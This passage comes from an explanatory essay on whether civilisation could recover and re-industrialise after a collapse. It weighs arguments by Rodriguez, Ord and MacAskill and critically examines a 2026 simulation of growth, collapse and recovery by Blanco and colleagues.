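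The fact that industrialisation arose independently only once doesn't show that it was unlikely. Rodriguez points out that factories and steam engines spread from Britain so quickly that no other society had time to invent them separately. Early farmers on different continents were isolated enough to develop agriculture independently. She also cites historians who think Rome and Song China came close to industrialising. The Song case is doubtful, because estimated output per head there was already falling well before the Mongol conquest. The historical evidence is consistent with the industrial revolution being either nearly inevitable or very lucky.

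### The optimistic case

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's future, argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that recovery would probably be easier than the first rise of civilisation. Civilisation has arisen independently at least seven times. Survivors of most disasters would start with crops and animals that took thousands of years to domesticate, and with ruins full of refined metal. Ord also expects them to reach coal more easily than eighteenth-century miners did, because abandoned mines would already be open.

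William MacAskill, another philosopher, reaches a similar conclusion in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), even for a catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of people. The 80 million survivors would about equal the population of the Roman Empire, though they would be scattered across the world. He is more worried about coal than Ord is, and wants people to leave the most accessible deposits in the ground, partly as insurance against a collapse.

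Their case is strong for recovery to a literate farming society with good metal tools. People have reached that stage repeatedly, and survivors would start with better crops and some understanding of germs. The seven independent civilisations are not evidence that survivors would industrialise again, because none of the early ones industrialised on its own. Abandoned mines also flood, and British mine owners bought some of the first steam engines to pump water out of their mines. These writers did not reach the same view entirely independently, since MacAskill advised Rodriguez on her research and Dartnell supervised it.

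### A simulation of the next thousand years

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates growth, collapse and recovery over a thousand years, partly to estimate how often distant civilisations might be detectable. The model was run 200 times for each of ten imagined futures. In each run, technology grows by a fixed amount every year while a stock of resources shrinks. A society collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It then loses some technology, lies dormant for a set period and restarts with part of its original resources.

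In the scenarios of Blanco and colleagues, a society is active for 38 to 100 per cent of the time. In the scenario with the lowest share, "Living with the Land", the society begins with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so the resources last 240 years. After each collapse it is dormant for 100 years and restarts with 60 units, which last 24 years. In a thousand years it is active for 240 + 6 × 24 = 384 years, or 38 per cent. This result follows from the chosen numbers, which Blanco and colleagues say are "not based on empirical observation".

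The simulation cannot test whether a society would recover, because every society that collapses restarts automatically after its delay. It also cannot show that the two futures without collapses are safe, because Blanco and colleagues set both resource use and the risk of disaster to zero in them, so nothing in the model could make them collapse.

They found that slower resource use and a fuller restoration of resources usually helped most. This helps show how the assumptions interact, but the ranking depends on how far they let each quantity vary. Losing more technology in a collapse had almost no effect, because a society in the model is active whenever it has resources, regardless of what its people still know how to do. They acknowledge that steady growth in technology is a large simplification, and that better technology would in reality give people access to more resources. They still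 conclude that a civilisation's fate is "less a matter of luck than of design", but they built much of that answer into the model by giving societies with different kinds of government different losses and recovery times.
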